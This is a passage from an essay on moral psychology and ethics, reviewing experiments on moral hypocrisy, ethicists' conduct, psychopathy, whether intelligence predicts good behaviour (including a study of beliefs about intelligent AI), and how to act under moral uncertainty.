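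Later versions tested how people could do this and still see themselves as moral. People who flipped the coin and took the good task rated the morality of their choice 7.11 on a nine-point scale, against 3.56 for those who took it without flipping. The researchers labelled the sides of the coin in case flippers had fudged which side meant what, but it made no difference. Among participants who were secretly watched, those who flipped, lost and took the good task anyway rated themselves 5.56, against 3.89 for those who never flipped. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, concluded that people often keep seeing themselves as moral by not comparing what they do with their own standards. When the researchers hung a mirror in the room, which makes people more aware of themselves, flippers no longer won more often than chance. But the mirror worked less well if nobody had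 mentioned the fair method beforehand, and four participants then said that taking the good task oneself was the moral choice.

The flippers may have been less cynical than this suggests. *A Dynamic Perspective on Moral Choice* argues that people flip in the hope of winning honestly, and look for a justification only once they have lost. If that is right, the flippers at first meant to be fair and gave way when being fair meant losing out, which is close to weakness of will. Batson and Elizabeth Thompson also found some of this, which they called "overpowered integrity" in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally*. According to Sie, when the penalty for doing a task badly was an electric shock, only 30 per cent used the coin and everyone took the good task. By contrast, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which reports three studies with 256 people, found that people would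 let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing.

Sie asks whether the participants did anything wrong. If you kneel to help a stranger pick up her shopping and spot a bracelet on the pavement, you needn't toss a coin for it with a passer-by who arrives a moment later. People who give themselves a low mark may only mean that they could have been more generous. This is a reasonable point about the first study, but it doesn't excuse the people who chose a fair method by flipping the coin, then took the prize after losing.

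The groups were also small, often about ten people. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested some other explanations of the results in *Moral hypocrisy* and found no support for them, but large studies by other teams would be more convincing. One such study tested a related claim. Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2007 that people judge a selfish act more leniently when a member of their own group commits it. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024) tested this with about 1,200 Americans in two experiments and did not reproduce the original results, although people did show some bias for or against groups. Batson's basic finding that people sometimes cheat on a coin flip is easy to believe, but finer details, such as the effect of the mirror, are less certain.

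### People who think about ethics for a living

One way to test whether people do wrong because they haven't thought hard enough about right and wrong is to see whether professors of ethics behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, eating meat, keeping in touch with one's mother and several other matters, and checked some of the answers against what people had done. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views, but according to Schwitzgebel's summary in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue.

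The researchers also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. According to BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, ethicists answered 62 per cent of them and professors outside philosophy 58 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of such emails answered about 64 per cent, which suggests that people's reports of their own conduct may be unreliable.

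Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, with 417 professors according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019). The ethicists again behaved no better on nearly every issue, but unlike those in the original survey, they reported eating less meat.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents its results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The challenge is real but limited, because a chemist knows as well as an ethicist that he should answer his students and ring his mother. The ethicist's extra knowledge concerns harder questions that seldom come up, such as whether one may kill one person to save five. The comparison therefore shows only that studying moral theory adds little to what most adults already know,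 not that moral judgment has no effect on conduct. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that people mostly aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who concludes that she should give away a tenth of her income may see that her colleagues give much less and feel no great need to hurry, which would be a failure at Rest's third part.

### How closely standards and conduct go together

Other psychologists expected a closer link with "moral identity", which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's idea of who they are. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) combined 111 studies in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior* and found a correlation of 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a large group behaved well on some occasion, a correlation of that size would mean that about 61 per cent of the half with stronger moral identities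 behaved well, compared with about 39 per cent of the other half. The correlation was larger in studies that relied entirely on what people said about themselves, so the true figure may be lower. Moral identity predicted conduct no better than other psychological measures do.

The quality of people's moral reasoning is also modestly linked to their behaviour, and explains at most perhaps a tenth of the differences in how they behave. The link is clearer at the extremes. Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies in 2006 and found that young offenders reasoned about moral dilemmas at a lower level than others their age. The gap was three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would put the average offender below about three-quarters of the others. Some of the gap may reflect schooling or time in prison.

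Moral judgments could have a large effect on what people do even when the correlations are this small. Suppose that every magistrate in a city cares equally about fairness, and that caring stops each of them from signing most of the unjust orders that would suit her. Their conduct would differ only because some are under more pressure than others. A psychologist who compared them would find no correlation between caring about fairness and acting fairly, although caring was preventing injustice every day. A better way to test whether a judgment affects behavior is to change the judgment and see what people do next.

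### An hour on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior*, tested whether studying an ethical argument changed what philosophy students in California bought. About half the students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a short film if they liked. The others did the same with an article about giving to charity. The researchers then obtained receipts for campus food from 495 students. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected those who read about meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel, after his work on ethicists, expected no detectable change.

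Cokelet and Singer were right. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) reports the same team's repeat of the study with new classes. It also describes a similar experiment in which Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students a talk on meat, climate change and health.

| Students | Purchases with meat, before | After | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First philosophy classes, larger purchases | 52% | 45% | 52%, then 52% |
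| Later philosophy classes, larger purchases | 51% | 42% | 52%, then 53% |
| Economics classes, lunches and dinners | about 58% | about 54% | 65–67% throughout |

The larger purchases are those of at least $4.99, which leaves out most snacks and drinks. In the first study, vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic led all the discussions about meat, so the students may have been responding to their teachers more than to the argument. In the second study, most of the teachers ate meat, and their students cut down by about as much. But only 113 of the 730 students had usable receipts, and among those who didn't see a film of factory farms, the fall in larger purchases was too small to distinguish from chance.

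Jalil's team first found that the students' meat purchases had gradually returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year. After following the students for longer, the team reported in 2023 that the reduction had in fact lasted three years.

The students' opinions changed more than their food purchases did. In the second study, the share who thought that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent after it. Yet 35 per cent of the larger purchases by students who thought it wrong still contained meat, compared with 50 per cent for the other students.

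The results from the charity classes were less encouraging. These students read an argument that it's wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life, but afterwards they were slightly less willing to give up expensive luxuries than the students who had studied meat. Perhaps they had a clearer idea of what they would have to give up. Swapping chicken for a cheese quesadilla is an easy way to act on one's principles, and a student can do it every day.

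### Judging without caring

The class changed what students did on average, which is good evidence that moral judgments motivate most people to some extent. But a single person who makes moral judgments and is not motivated by them at all would refute the motivation claim, and psychopaths are the usual candidates. According to *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010), psychopathic traits include superficial charm, callousness, dishonesty and a lack of guilt. People have these traits to different degrees, so no sharp line separates psychopaths from everyone else.

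Early evidence suggested that psychopaths don't understand morality. Children as young as three can tell that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. James Blair gave a test of this kind to a small group of psychopaths, who failed to make the distinction. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, they tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, even with permission. This is a strange mistake for people who supposedly have no morals. Blair's psychopaths were in custody, so they may have wanted to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts they would judge were wrong whatever the rules said, so that condemning everything would not help them. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

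*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people and found only a small relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. Some studies suggest where the difference lies. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found in three studies that people with more psychopathic traits judged physical harm much as others do, but were worse at judging acts that frighten people. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found that such people differed in what they would choose to do in a dilemma, but not in what they thought acceptable. *Moral identity in psychopathy* reports that they also care less about being moral people, and that differences in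 their moral judgments don't explain this.

Many people with strong psychopathic traits seem to judge right and wrong much as others do but care less. An internalist will reply that they are only reporting what society condemns, which is hard to rule out with questionnaires. In one study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers tried to separate people's own judgments from their reports of society's by asking some participants what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. They concluded that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both.

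These studies also compare averages, so they can show that one group cares less than another, but not that anyone doesn't care at all. They make it more plausible that someone could sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, but none of them has identified such a person.

### Why the gap doesn't show that the ability is missing

Failing to use a moral ability is weak evidence of lacking it. A mirror seems to have been enough to make Batson's participants accept the result of the coin toss. Neither a mirror nor a 50-minute class could have given people a moral capacity so quickly, so those who changed their behaviour must have had it already. Smith's test for whether a person could have done otherwise leads to the same conclusion.

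By the same test, the ability is missing only if hardly any change in circumstances would bring it out. This is hard to establish, even for psychopaths. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. At first, areas that normally respond to other people's feelings were less active in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. This brain activity doesn't prove compassion, because the offenders may have been able to imagine pain without minding it. But some of them seem to have had more capacity for empathy than they normally used.

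## Whether more intelligent people behave better

If people have more moral ability than they normally use, intelligence might help them use more of it. A quick-thinking person may notice sooner that a remark will hurt, or find a way to keep two promises that seem to conflict. The conduct claim, that greater intelligence makes people behave better, is about cause and effect in large numbers of people, so we can't settle it with invented examples about magistrates.

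Good behaviour is weak evidence that intelligence is inherently moral if self-interest would produce the same behaviour. A woman with a career to lose has a selfish reason not to shoplift, and so does a man who helps a colleague because he expects the favour to be returned. Hume's sensible knave would behave well in both cases. The best evidence comes from situations in which people must give something up to behave well and nobody will find out whether they did. Even that evidence has other possible explanations, because people who do well on intelligence tests tend to have had richer parents and more schooling, and either could explain how they behave.

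### Cooperation that pays

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) divided University of Warwick students into higher and lower scorers on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. The students then played a prisoner's dilemma with others from the same group, without knowing how the groups had been chosen. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points you would get.

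| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

Whatever your partner does, you get more in that round by defecting. But if you both defect, you get 25 points each instead of the 48 you would each get by cooperating. Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, or three more rounds on average. Defecting on a cooperative partner gains you 2 points now, but if your partner then defects for the rest of the game, you lose 23 points in each later round, or about 69 in all.

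Higher and lower scorers cooperated about equally at first. By the end, higher scorers cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and lower scorers about 40 per cent. Much of the gap came from mistakes. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, giving up a good partnership for 2 points. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. In games where breaking an agreement offered no quick gain, the two groups kept their agreements about equally well.

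The higher scorers don't seem to have been kinder. The groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, both groups cooperated much less and most of the gap between them disappeared, except in one unusual session. People who scored high on agreeableness, by contrast, cooperated more from the first round, before they could know whether cooperating would benefit them.

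Prudent cooperation still benefits other people, and lower scorers did better in mixed groups than among themselves. But in a later experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*), players cooperated less when they learned about one another's intelligence, because higher scorers trusted lower scorers less.

### Crime

The largest studies of intelligence and conduct use criminal records. In 2012, Thomas Frisell and colleagues studied about 700,000 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test when the army called them up. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction for a violent crime, and this link was almost unchanged after allowing for their parents' social position. But the link was about half as strong when the researchers compared full brothers. Brothers grow up in the same home, so some of the original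 link must come from differences between families. The rest may be due to intelligence, or to something that happened to only one brother, such as a head injury.

Maria Ttofi and colleagues combined several long-term studies in 2016 and also found that more intelligent children were less likely to become offenders, especially if they were already at high risk. A bright boy from a violent home may do well at school and so have more to lose by offending, in which case prudence would again explain why he avoids crime.

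In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested whether clever offenders are just better at avoiding the police. They asked young people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, about offences the police had never heard of. The offenders who had escaped notice had IQ scores about as low as those of offenders the police knew about.

These studies mostly cover theft, vandalism and violence, rather than crimes such as price-fixing or embezzling a pension fund, which require a responsible job that intelligence helps people get. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson reported that 465 people with very high IQs, many of them members of a high-IQ society, admitted to more offences than a comparison group did. People who volunteer to list their crimes may not be typical, so this is much weaker evidence than the Swedish records. Obeying the law also isn't always the decent thing to do, since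 people in Germany in 1942 risked severe punishment for hiding a Jewish neighbour.

### Lies that nobody can check

Experiments on private lying come closer to the ideal test. In Ruffle and Tobol's *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2016), 427 Israeli soldiers each rolled a die out of sight and reported the number. Each point they reported let them leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. Nobody could check a soldier's roll, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so the researchers could estimate from a group's average how much it had lied.

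Soldiers who scored 52 or more on the army's entrance assessment, the minimum for officer training, reported an average of exactly 3.5, while the others reported 4.21. This difference may not support the conduct claim, because the assessment isn't an intelligence test. For men, a third of the score comes from an interview that partly judges their honesty, and another sixth comes from their school record, including any trouble they got into. The difference may simply reflect the army's ability to identify dishonest recruits.

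Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment with 156 civilians in a Jerusalem shopping mall, paying them cash and giving them a short version of Raven's test. Among those who got nine or fewer of the twelve questions right, 47.5 per cent claimed to have rolled a six, compared with about 11 per cent of those who got eleven or twelve right. A fair die lands on six about 17 per cent of the time.

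However, 11 per cent is lower than honest reporting should produce. The best scorers also reported too few ones, twos and threes, so fours and fives made up about half of their reports instead of a third. The groups were small, so chance may have played a part, but some of these people were probably telling smaller lies. The researchers who invented the game had noticed similar behaviour among Swiss students and, according to The Independent, suggested that people choose smaller lies because they are more likely to get away with them. If so, intelligence led some people to tell smaller, more believable lies rather than to be honest.

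Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether intelligence and cheating are linked. Ruffle and Tobol cite one study that found no relationship between the two and another in which people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning cheated more. In *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, Kaushik, Singh and Chakravarty (2022) call the effect of ability ambiguous and list several studies in which more able people cheated more, including one of real exams in a psychology course.

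Studies of cheating at school may also overstate the link between intelligence and honesty, because a child who already knows the answers has little reason to copy them. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested over 10,000 American children and estimated a very large correlation between intelligence and deceit, of −0.5 to −0.6, but much of the deceit was cheating on tests.

People may also lie for unselfish reasons. Drouvelis and Pearce's *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021) reported that people with high Raven scores were honest when a lie would benefit only themselves, but not when it would benefit a charity. The published version, *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2022), reports only limited evidence that intelligent people lie more for a charity. If the result holds up, they might do so out of generosity or because the charity gives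 them a better excuse.

### Giving money to strangers

In a dictator game, a researcher gives one player some money and lets her decide how much to give to a stranger. The stranger can't reward or punish her, so a purely prudent player keeps everything.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had 446 people from the Tokyo suburbs play several games of this kind. In 2014 they reported that 31 of them had kept all the money every time, and that these 31 had high IQs and tended to think carefully before deciding. Some intelligent people evidently work out that they won't gain by sharing, and so keep the money. But 31 people can't show how intelligent people behave on average, and many others with high IQs did share.

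Among American students, the results depend on the measure of ability. Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues found in 2013 that students with better maths scores on university admission tests gave more in a dictator game, while those with better university grades gave less. Grades also reflect hard work and perhaps competitiveness, so both results may be right, but together they don't show a clear effect of intelligence.

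A 2009 study of trainee truck drivers by Stephen Burks and colleagues is more encouraging. The drivers played a single round of a trust game, in which the first player can send money to a second, who decides how much to send back. According to Proto and colleagues, more intelligent drivers sent more when they went first. When they went second, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. Because there was only one round, they could not earn back the money they returned. Intelligence seems to have made these drivers more attentive to what their partners had done, which is part of fairness, but also less forgiving.

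### Prejudice towards different people

In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri used two British surveys covering 15,874 people and found that children with lower intelligence scores grew up to express more racism. They thought this was partly because these children were more likely to adopt right-wing ideologies and had less contact with people from other groups.

The link between intelligence and prejudice depends on whether a study measures only racism or prejudice against a wider range of groups. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, examined a representative sample of 5,914 Americans who had rated their feelings about many kinds of people (24 groups, according to the psychology news site PsyPost). People with lower cognitive ability scores were more prejudiced against groups that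 Americans see as liberal, unconventional or not freely chosen, such as ethnic minorities and gay people. People with higher scores were more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative, conventional and freely chosen, such as Christian fundamentalists. Overall, people with lower and higher scores showed about the same amount of prejudice.

This doesn't show that both sets of people were equally unjust. It can be reasonable to reject fundamentalists' beliefs, but not to object to a person's skin colour. Still, disliking a group for its beliefs can lead someone to treat an individual member unfairly. The survey measured feelings, so it can't show who would refuse to hire whom. Its measure of intelligence was also narrow. Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that it was essentially a vocabulary test.

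More intelligent people may also be better at knowing which prejudices to hide. The sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke found in 2016 that white Americans with larger vocabularies expressed less prejudice against Black people and supported racial equality more in principle, but were no more likely to support several policies meant to achieve it. This suggests that agreeing with a principle on a questionnaire shows little about what a person would give up for it. It doesn't prove hypocrisy, because people can oppose such policies for respectable reasons.

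More intelligent people don't generally profess stronger moral values either. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes two studies in which more intelligent people endorsed all the moral values measured less strongly. They may care less about these values, or be warier of agreeing strongly with a sentence that has obvious exceptions.

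### Scientists under the Nazis

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a historical test, which Dung repeats. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, whereas much of the German population did. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. If this is right, their intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism.

Many of them had little choice about leaving. In April 1933 the new government passed a law removing most Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities, and more than a thousand academics lost their posts. A Jewish physicist didn't need unusual moral insight to reject the party that had dismissed him. A test of Aaronson's idea has to look at scientists the Nazis would have been happy to keep.

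These scientists behaved very differently. Erwin Schrödinger, who wasn't Jewish, left Berlin in 1933. Max von Laue stayed and publicly defended Einstein's work. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, led a campaign against "Jewish physics", and Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, joined the Nazi party. Werner Heisenberg, whom Dung calls perhaps the most striking exception, never joined the party, but he stayed and worked on the wartime uranium project. Most of their colleagues kept their jobs and said little in public.

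The comparison with the general population is also less flattering to intellectuals than it seems. The Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote in March 1933, so most voters chose another party even when many of the Nazis' opponents were under arrest. Nazi students had taken over the national student union in 1931, well before Hitler came to power. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45 per cent of German doctors eventually joined the party, a much higher proportion than of Germans in general. Some joined to help their careers, especially once the exclusion of Jewish doctors had created vacancies, but their education did not stop them from joining for personal gain.

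Highly educated men also organized the murders. Michael Wildt studied 221 leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the Gestapo and the mobile killing squads, and found that about two-thirds had been to university and about a third had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded men who helped murder more than 33,000 Jews in two days at Babyn Yar, outside Kyiv, in September 1941.

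Doctorates are weak evidence of intelligence, but the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert also gave IQ tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg in 1945. Most scored well above average, and Hermann Göring scored 138. This doesn't show that intelligence made them worse, since governments of all kinds tend to promote capable people.

Aaronson may still be right that the very best scientists behaved better than their neighbours. But they had foreign friends and international reputations, and they could find work abroad more easily than a village schoolteacher. Nobody has separated the effect of their intelligence from that of these advantages.

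### Rising test scores and moral progress

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker suggests that people who are used to thinking abstractly find it easier to set aside their own point of view, and that this helped to reduce war and cruelty and to extend rights to women and minorities. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, with the biggest gains in abstract reasoning. This trend is known as the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. Pinker draws on Singer's idea that consistency pushes people towards impartiality.

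Flynn told a story about his father, born in 1885, that illustrates Pinker's point. Flynn and his brother asked their father how he would feel if he woke up with black skin. He replied that it was a stupid question, because nobody's skin had ever turned black. Because he wouldn't imagine the role reversal, an argument that depended on it couldn't move him.

Pinker also cites a study by Ian Deary and colleagues of about 7,000 people born in Britain in 1970. Those with higher test scores at the age of ten were less racist at thirty and more in favour of women going out to work, even after the researchers allowed for education and social class. But these were survey answers from people who grew up when educated opinion already favoured equality. Clever children may learn the approved views of their time more quickly, even when some of those views are very bad, as they were in 1900.

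The dates don't fit Pinker's account neatly either. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, long before test scores rose. The American murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, while scores were rising. In Norway, average scores have fallen among men born since the mid-1970s, and nobody has shown that Norwegians have become crueller. Pinker can reply that reason was only one of several causes, along with stronger governments, trade and greater self-control. This makes his account more believable but also makes the contribution of reasoning very hard to measure.

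It is also unclear whether people became more intelligent or only more used to abstract questions. Flynn's father may have been as bright as his sons but had less of the schooling that rewards hypothetical thinking. If so, Pinker's proposal is mainly about the benefits of an education that teaches people to take hypothetical questions seriously. Such an education may cause moral progress, but that gives no reason to expect the more intelligent of two equally educated people to be kinder.

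### Why people expect the clever to be good

Many people nevertheless seem to expect more intelligent people to behave better. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with a total of 3,895 participants. Four were only about artificial intelligence, and the other five compared people's expectations of an AI called OmegaAI and a man called Tom.

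In one study, participants read that Tom or OmegaAI had very low intelligence until a pill or a technical breakthrough raised it to a superhuman level. The researchers told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. They asked about moral competence, such as understanding moral rules, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others. On a seven-point scale, participants expected Tom's competence to rise by about 2.4 points and his motivation by about 0.8. They expected OmegaAI's competence to rise by about as much, but its motivation to rise by roughly 1.75 points.

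It was reasonable to expect more competence, because a man of very low intelligence may not understand why an act is wrong. Expecting more motivation is harder to justify, since nothing in the story gave Tom or OmegaAI kinder goals. Participants trusted Tom no more after he gained his new abilities and thought him more dangerous, but they trusted OmegaAI more.

The expectation about machines has some basis in experience. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems now tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments, but they attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training. Someone who credits intelligence instead may trust a system that never had this training.

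These studies measured beliefs about imaginary characters, so the results could have been the same whether or not intelligent people behave better. But the belief that intelligent people are more moral could affect the evidence about real people. A teacher who assumes that a bright boy is honest may not check whether he copied his essay, and his clean record will then seem to confirm her assumption. People also infer intelligence from morality. In another of the studies, making Tom more moral raised his expected intelligence by more than making him intelligent had raised his expected morality. If people overestimate the intelligence of their kind friends, they will think they know many kind, clever people, even if kindness and intelligence are unrelated.

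## How uncertainty and error bear on being good

Even highly intelligent people often have to act before they know everything that matters. A careful doctor can give the wrong drug, and a conscientious magistrate can reason from a principle that later generations will find appalling. If being good means reliably judging and acting well for the right reasons, that standard must allow some mistakes, or nobody would meet it, but it can't allow every sincere mistake, because many people who took part in atrocities believed they were doing right.

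### Uncertainty about facts and about morality

The magistrate can be unsure about a fact, such as whether the defendant will come back to court, or about morality, such as whether it is ever right to jail a man who has not been convicted.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Alice, who is uncertain only about morality. She has £20, enough for a pleasant meal out or for four mosquito nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what each purchase would do, but she may still not know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

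People can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. In another of the book's examples, Sophie believes it is wrong to eat any animal that counts as a person, but she isn't sure whether a chicken does. She can't tell whether she lacks facts about what chickens experience or is unsure which experiences would make a chicken a person.

### A drug that is certain not to be the best

People use "right" both for the act that would in fact turn out best and for the act that makes the most sense on the evidence. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, showed how much these can differ with the case of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't find out which.

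Suppose that partial relief is worth 8, a complete cure 10 and the patient's death −100 (the numbers are illustrative). Drug A is then worth 8. Since B is as likely to kill as to cure, it is worth:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45

Drug C is worth −45 too. Jill should give drug A, even though she is certain it isn't the best drug on her shelf. She would need to be more than 98 per cent sure that B was the cure for B to be the better choice.

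Feeling almost certain might not be enough to justify an action. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who put their chance of error at one in a thousand were wrong 19 per cent of the time. If Jill were that confident about giving drug B, she would calculate its expected value as 9.89, but if she were wrong as often as those people, it would be −10.9.

Some philosophers insist that Jill, strictly speaking, does something wrong when she gives drug A, because another drug would have cured her patient. They can still think a good doctor would do the same. On this view, a conscientious person may deliberately do what she believes is wrong, which may sound odd. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she will never choose what she believes is wrong over something she believes is right. Jill doesn't do that, because she has no belief about which of the other drugs is the right one.

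Her choice is reasonable only because she can't learn more. If she could have found out which drug was lethal by calling the manufacturer, giving drug A without calling would have been lazy. The magistrate who signs the prosecutor's form unread can't defend the order as reasonable on the evidence she had, because she chose not to look at the rest.

Jackson used this reasoning to explain why people who want to do good may concentrate on their family and friends. They can usually predict more accurately what will help someone they know well. This is sensible for many good deeds, but it doesn't apply to Alice, who already knows what the mosquito nets will do.

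### Acting when moral views conflict

MacAskill and colleagues think people should deal with moral uncertainty the way Jill deals with her uncertainty about the drugs. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its "choiceworthiness". To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, a person rates the option according to each moral view she finds at all plausible, multiplies each rating by her confidence in that view, and adds up the results.

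Suppose the magistrate can either detain the defendant or release him under a nightly curfew. She is 70 per cent confident that public safety can justify detention. If it can, detaining him is worth 10 and the curfew is worth 8. But she gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that jailing an unconvicted man is a grave wrong. If that view is right, detaining him is worth −100 and the curfew is worth 0.

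- Detention: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23
- Curfew: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6

She should choose the curfew, even though she thinks detention is probably better. The curfew is nearly as good if she is right about public safety, and detention is terrible if she is wrong.

A simpler rule would be to act on whichever moral view seems most likely, and the magistrate would then detain him. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result of this rule depends on how finely people divide up moral views. A woman might be 98 per cent sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she divides her confidence among 98 versions of this view, at 1 per cent each. She gives the other 2 per cent to the view that only the total benefit matters. That is her most likely single view, so under the rule she would act on it, although she is almost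 certain that it's false.

The book also has a moral counterpart to the case of Jill. Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her disabled, with a welfare of 50. It would cure Charlotte completely, giving her a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, both will survive with a welfare of 49 each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

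| | Only human welfare counts | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial isn't the best option on either view, so Susan is certain that it's slightly wrong. But if she gives it all to one patient, she risks doing something much worse.

The best argument for treating factual and moral uncertainty alike comes from the example of Sophie deciding whether to order chicken. If doubts about the facts should make her cautious but moral doubts should not, she has to find out which kind she has before she can decide, which seems absurd. MacAskill and colleagues respond to the objection that basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that one is true. They answer that the thousandth digit of π couldn't have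 been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out would still be sensible to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

Brian Weatherson raised a different objection in *Running Risks Morally* (2014). He thinks a good person cares about things like other people's welfare, and that someone who hedges between moral views to avoid wrongdoing is making a fetish of rightness. Michael Smith made a similar complaint about a father who helps his children because it is right. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both other people's welfare and doing right. Someone who comes to believe that she has been treating people wrongly should start to care about those people, and her wish to do right can lead her to do so. The magistrate needs this wish too, because she sympathizes with both the defendant and his possible victims, and she can't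 decide from sympathy alone how much weight to give each of them.

### Whether moral views share a scale

The magistrate's sum works only if the 10 and the −100 measure the same thing. Critics doubt that anyone can compare moral views this way. If one view is about total welfare and another is about rights, it is hard to see what could make a violated right ten times as important as a given gain in welfare.

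MacAskill and colleagues point out that people find some of these comparisons natural. For example, a man who becomes convinced that animals matter usually concludes that buying meat is more serious than he had thought, not that human suffering is less serious.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness that doesn't belong to any particular theory. Suppose a woman used to put her family first and now believes that everyone matters equally. She could mean that strangers matter as much as she used to think her family did, or that her family matters as little as she used to think strangers did. She would rank her options in the same order either way, but she would think more was at stake in the first case. They therefore treat these as two theories and ask which she has better reason to believe. If she changed her mind because it seemed arbitrary who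 her relatives were, they think she should mostly believe the first theory, that strangers matter more than she used to think.

They have other methods for views that can't be compared. One adjusts the ratings so that they have the same spread on every view. If a view ranks the options but doesn't specify how much better one is than another, they use a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in the ranking.

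The single scale is the most doubtful part of this, and it will appeal mainly to people who already think reasons have a strength independent of anyone's opinion. But rough comparisons are often enough. The magistrate should choose the curfew as long as detention is worth less than about −4.7 on the stricter view, so her figure of −100 could be twenty times too large without changing her decision.

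### When one extreme view takes over

Expected choiceworthiness has a worse problem with views on which some acts are infinitely wrong. In the book's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone slight harm. He is 99 per cent sure that he ought to lie, but he gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that lying is absolutely wrong whatever the consequences. If "absolutely wrong" means a rating of minus infinity, 1 per cent of that is still minus infinity. Doug should then let ten people die, according to expected choiceworthiness, because of a view he hardly believes.

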